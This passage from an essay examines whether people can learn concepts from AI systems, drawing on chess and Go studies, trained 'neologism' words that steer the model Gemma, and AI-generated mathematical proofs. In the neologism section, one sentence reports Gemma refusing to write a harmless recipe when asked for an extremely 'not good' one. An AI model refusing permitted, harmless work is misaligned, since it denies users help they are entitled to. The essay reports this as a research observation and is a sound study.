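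The players also already knew the individual ideas, such as provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. A player might therefore have learned to recognise something that nobody can yet describe, or might have learned only that AlphaZero puts less weight on keeping valuable pieces than people do. Researchers could test which by asking the players to sort new positions by concept, or to invent positions that illustrate one.

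People may also be able to learn from chess networks other than AlphaZero. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that human chess concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers of another strong chess network.

### What Go players learned

In 2016 another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, who knew of no human principle that recommended it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write that people still don't understand the general concept behind the move.

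People play Go differently since superhuman programs appeared. Professionals now often invade a corner very early in the game, which teachers used to discourage. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved significantly after the superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried in the same situation, and these new moves became better.

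This evidence comes from a whole profession over several years rather than from a few puzzles. But a player can memorise a program's reply to a common opening without knowing why it works, and the reply would still count as a new and better move. The study shows that people play better Go when they can learn from machines, but not how much of the improvement comes from new concepts.

### New words for machine concepts

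Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people will need neologisms, or new words, to discuss the concepts machines use. Chess players, for example, have words such as "fork" and "pin" for patterns they often need to discuss. The researchers think familiar words can mislead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A made-up name would have reminded people that what the neuron detects may differ from what they mean by sentiment.

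They also describe a way to add such a word to a language model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the method works as follows:

1. Researchers add a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and give it a list of numbers of its own.
2. They write requests that use the word, and pair each with a response that fits the intended concept and one that doesn't.
3. A training program adjusts the new word's numbers until the model favours the fitting responses. It changes nothing else, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

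They used one of their words to tell Gemma, a Google model, to respect a requested length. When they used ordinary English to ask for long answers, Gemma never met the length limits in their test. When they replaced "ensure" with the new word, it met them much more often.

Another word was for diversity. Without it, Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7 when it had to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. It had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses, whereas random guessing would have about a 69% chance in ten (1 − (8/9)^10). The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and much more likely to include the right number.

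In both cases a machine learned a human concept. Conversely, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word to mean whatever Gemma scored highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused to give a recipe. Its scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "good" responses and 3.2 for "not good" ones. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but they can express what they learned with words they already had, such as "effusive" and "refusal".

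A useful word has to apply to more than one situation and still tell the listener something. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around someone's table, which would have little use because the same arrangement hardly ever recurs. "Thing" applies to everything, so it conveys almost nothing. "Doomscrolling" is specific enough to be informative and general enough to use often. The researchers think descriptions of neural networks can also be too specific or too general. A list of every calculation in a network is too detailed to reuse, while a summary of its test scores reveals little about how it works.

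The learner must also know enough to grasp the concept, which is why Hewitt and colleagues approve of teaching AlphaZero's concepts to champions, who already know most of what a person would need. A word alone doesn't supply the concept, just as a talking bat's word for echolocation wouldn't tell people what echolocating is like. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that people might be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, though only at great length. They argue that new words make communication practical, which can be true even if human language can already express every machine concept.

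### Asking a model what its word means

Language models can try to explain themselves, much as an alien can in Hofweber's test. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, a new word moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual responses to the examples used to train it.

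They then asked the model what the words meant. It had never seen a definition of any of them, but it described the word for wrong answers as involving a "complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check such descriptions, the researchers replaced the word in a request with a description compiled from the model's answers to a questionnaire. The descriptions moved the model's behaviour 83% of the way on average, nearly as far as the words themselves. For a word that made the model say "like" more often, the description moved it only 32% of the way.

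Some explanations worked for machines but would not help a person. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for its single-sentence word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of Gemini, a stronger Google model, from 37 sentences to four. Few people would guess that "lack" meant "brief". Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

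In this case people found out what "lack" meant to the models by counting sentences. For a concept that people didn't already have, they would have nothing to count, and they might learn nothing from a description that worked on another machine. The experiment tested only models, so it shows that a machine can sometimes put a learned concept into words, but not that people can learn an unfamiliar concept this way. Researchers could test that by giving people the model's description and asking them to pick out new responses that fit it.

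### A machine's proof that people simplified

Mathematics offers another test, because anyone who wants to use a machine's proof has to work out its ideas. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents a result that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found. It disproved two assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. The first problem, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and researchers had long assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. The new method takes about n^1.9992. The second problem is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, and the result reduces its exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

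Both problems reduce to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result matter. Fast methods for multiplying tables split the work into a branching tree of smaller calculations, which together produce every entry. Claude's algorithm follows only the branches needed for the wanted entries. This wouldn't work well with most methods, because even a few wanted entries might need nearly all the branches. But in a method based on an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, the wanted entries share enough branches that the algorithm can skip many of the others.

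Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked to understand the algorithm, then simplified, strengthened and extended it, and wrote their account so that non-experts could follow it. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), appeared the same month.

People clearly learned something from a machine here. But the parts of the idea were decades old, and the two researchers had already tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. They may have needed a new combination of known ideas more than a new concept. The same applies to AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, though people can state the idea behind the algorithm much more clearly than the idea behind the sacrifice.

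### Proofs that people can't yet follow

Other proofs from 2026 have been much harder to learn from. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but could learn little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown thought the proof might help the field after serious rewriting.

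Part of the difficulty may be poor writing. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. Readers who struggle with the paper may be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

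In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a written proof would be far too long for anyone to check, so he published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean expressed full confidence in the proof. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports Alpöge's joke that a readable version would take some 250,000 pages. Reading that many at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

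A long proof may contain a short idea. In October, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page. Someone who tried to read the original in its first week might have mistaken a bad explanation for an idea they couldn't understand.

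Terence Tao gives an older example, the four-colour theorem, in interviews summarised in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. The theorem says that any map on a flat surface can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a large number of cases, and Tao says there is still no conceptually clear proof. Fifty years without one is stronger evidence of a human limit than a few weeks would be, but the theorem may have no simpler explanation for people to find.

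In the same interviews, Daniel Litt distinguishes a proof that is badly explained from one that is too complicated to read in a lifetime. Neither would involve ineffable facts, meaning facts that human language can't state, because a long proof only exceeds a reader's time and memory. Someone who read all of it might still not grasp why the theorem is true, but they would have access to the fact without understanding it intuitively, as people do with quantum mechanics. Mathematical proofs are therefore a good test of whether people can learn a machine's ideas, but they are unlikely to reveal ineffable facts.

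### Which lessons get reported

The successes come from a selected group of concepts. Schut and colleagues considered only concepts that correspond to a simple direction in AlphaZero's network, and kept those that another network could learn. They then taught these concepts to grandmasters, who were unusually likely to understand them. If people could learn only 20 of every 1,000 concepts in AlphaZero, and the filters happened to keep mostly those 20, the grandmasters would have improved just as they did. The study is therefore evidence that people can learn some machine concepts, but it can't show what proportion.

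Mathematicians make similar choices. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, working with Claude, also generated some slightly faster algorithms but left them out of their paper because these were much more complicated. This made sense because they wanted readers to understand the main idea, but it means the published result is easier to learn from than some of what the machine produced. More generally, people can write clearly only about ideas they have understood.

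Journalists have the opposite incentive, because a famous problem with an unreadable solution makes a better story than a routine proof that experts quickly understood. So we can't use a count of either the successes or the failures in the news to estimate how much people can learn. Researchers could test this more fairly by choosing machine concepts at random, before anyone knows which are teachable, and reporting every result.

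### What a convincing failure would look like

The five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve are weak evidence of a limit. The players had little time, and with about four puzzles per concept before and after studying, one unlucky answer could hide real learning. A learner that fails with a few examples may also just need better teaching. In one of Hewitt and colleagues' neologism experiments, Gemma had to write responses that Gemini would find more probable than a reference answer. It succeeded 28% of the time after seeing five examples, but 67% of the time after it was trained on a word for the concept.

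For a failure to learn a machine's concept to be convincing, researchers would first have to show that the machine used the concept, for instance by removing it and finding that the machine did worse on new problems. They would also need to know that the lessons contained enough information, which they could check with a student network like Schut and colleagues'. If a weaker network learned the concept from a set of positions but people learned nothing from them, the positions must have contained what a learner needed, although perhaps in a form that suited only networks. The researchers would therefore have to try other methods, such as letting people play against the machine, question it and use any tools they liked.

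Anyone who claims that people can't learn a machine's concept would also have to rule out limits of memory. Suppose that strong chess players spent five years studying two machine concepts, using computers to keep track of the variations. One concept was a complicated mixture of familiar ideas, and the two had been equally hard for the student network to learn. If the players steadily improved at new puzzles for the mixture but never improved at puzzles for the other concept, limited memory or lack of effort would be a poor explanation. The case would be stronger if people who had started as children did no better, and if the machine had tried throughout to explain the concept in clear English.

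Even then, the players could name the concept and ask the machine whether it applied to a new position. On Millikan's account, this might be enough for them to have the concept, just as people born blind can have the concept of red. McGinn would say they still couldn't grasp it. A failure like this would be good evidence for cognitive closure, but weaker evidence for ineffable facts, since the players could still use the name to say true things about chess.
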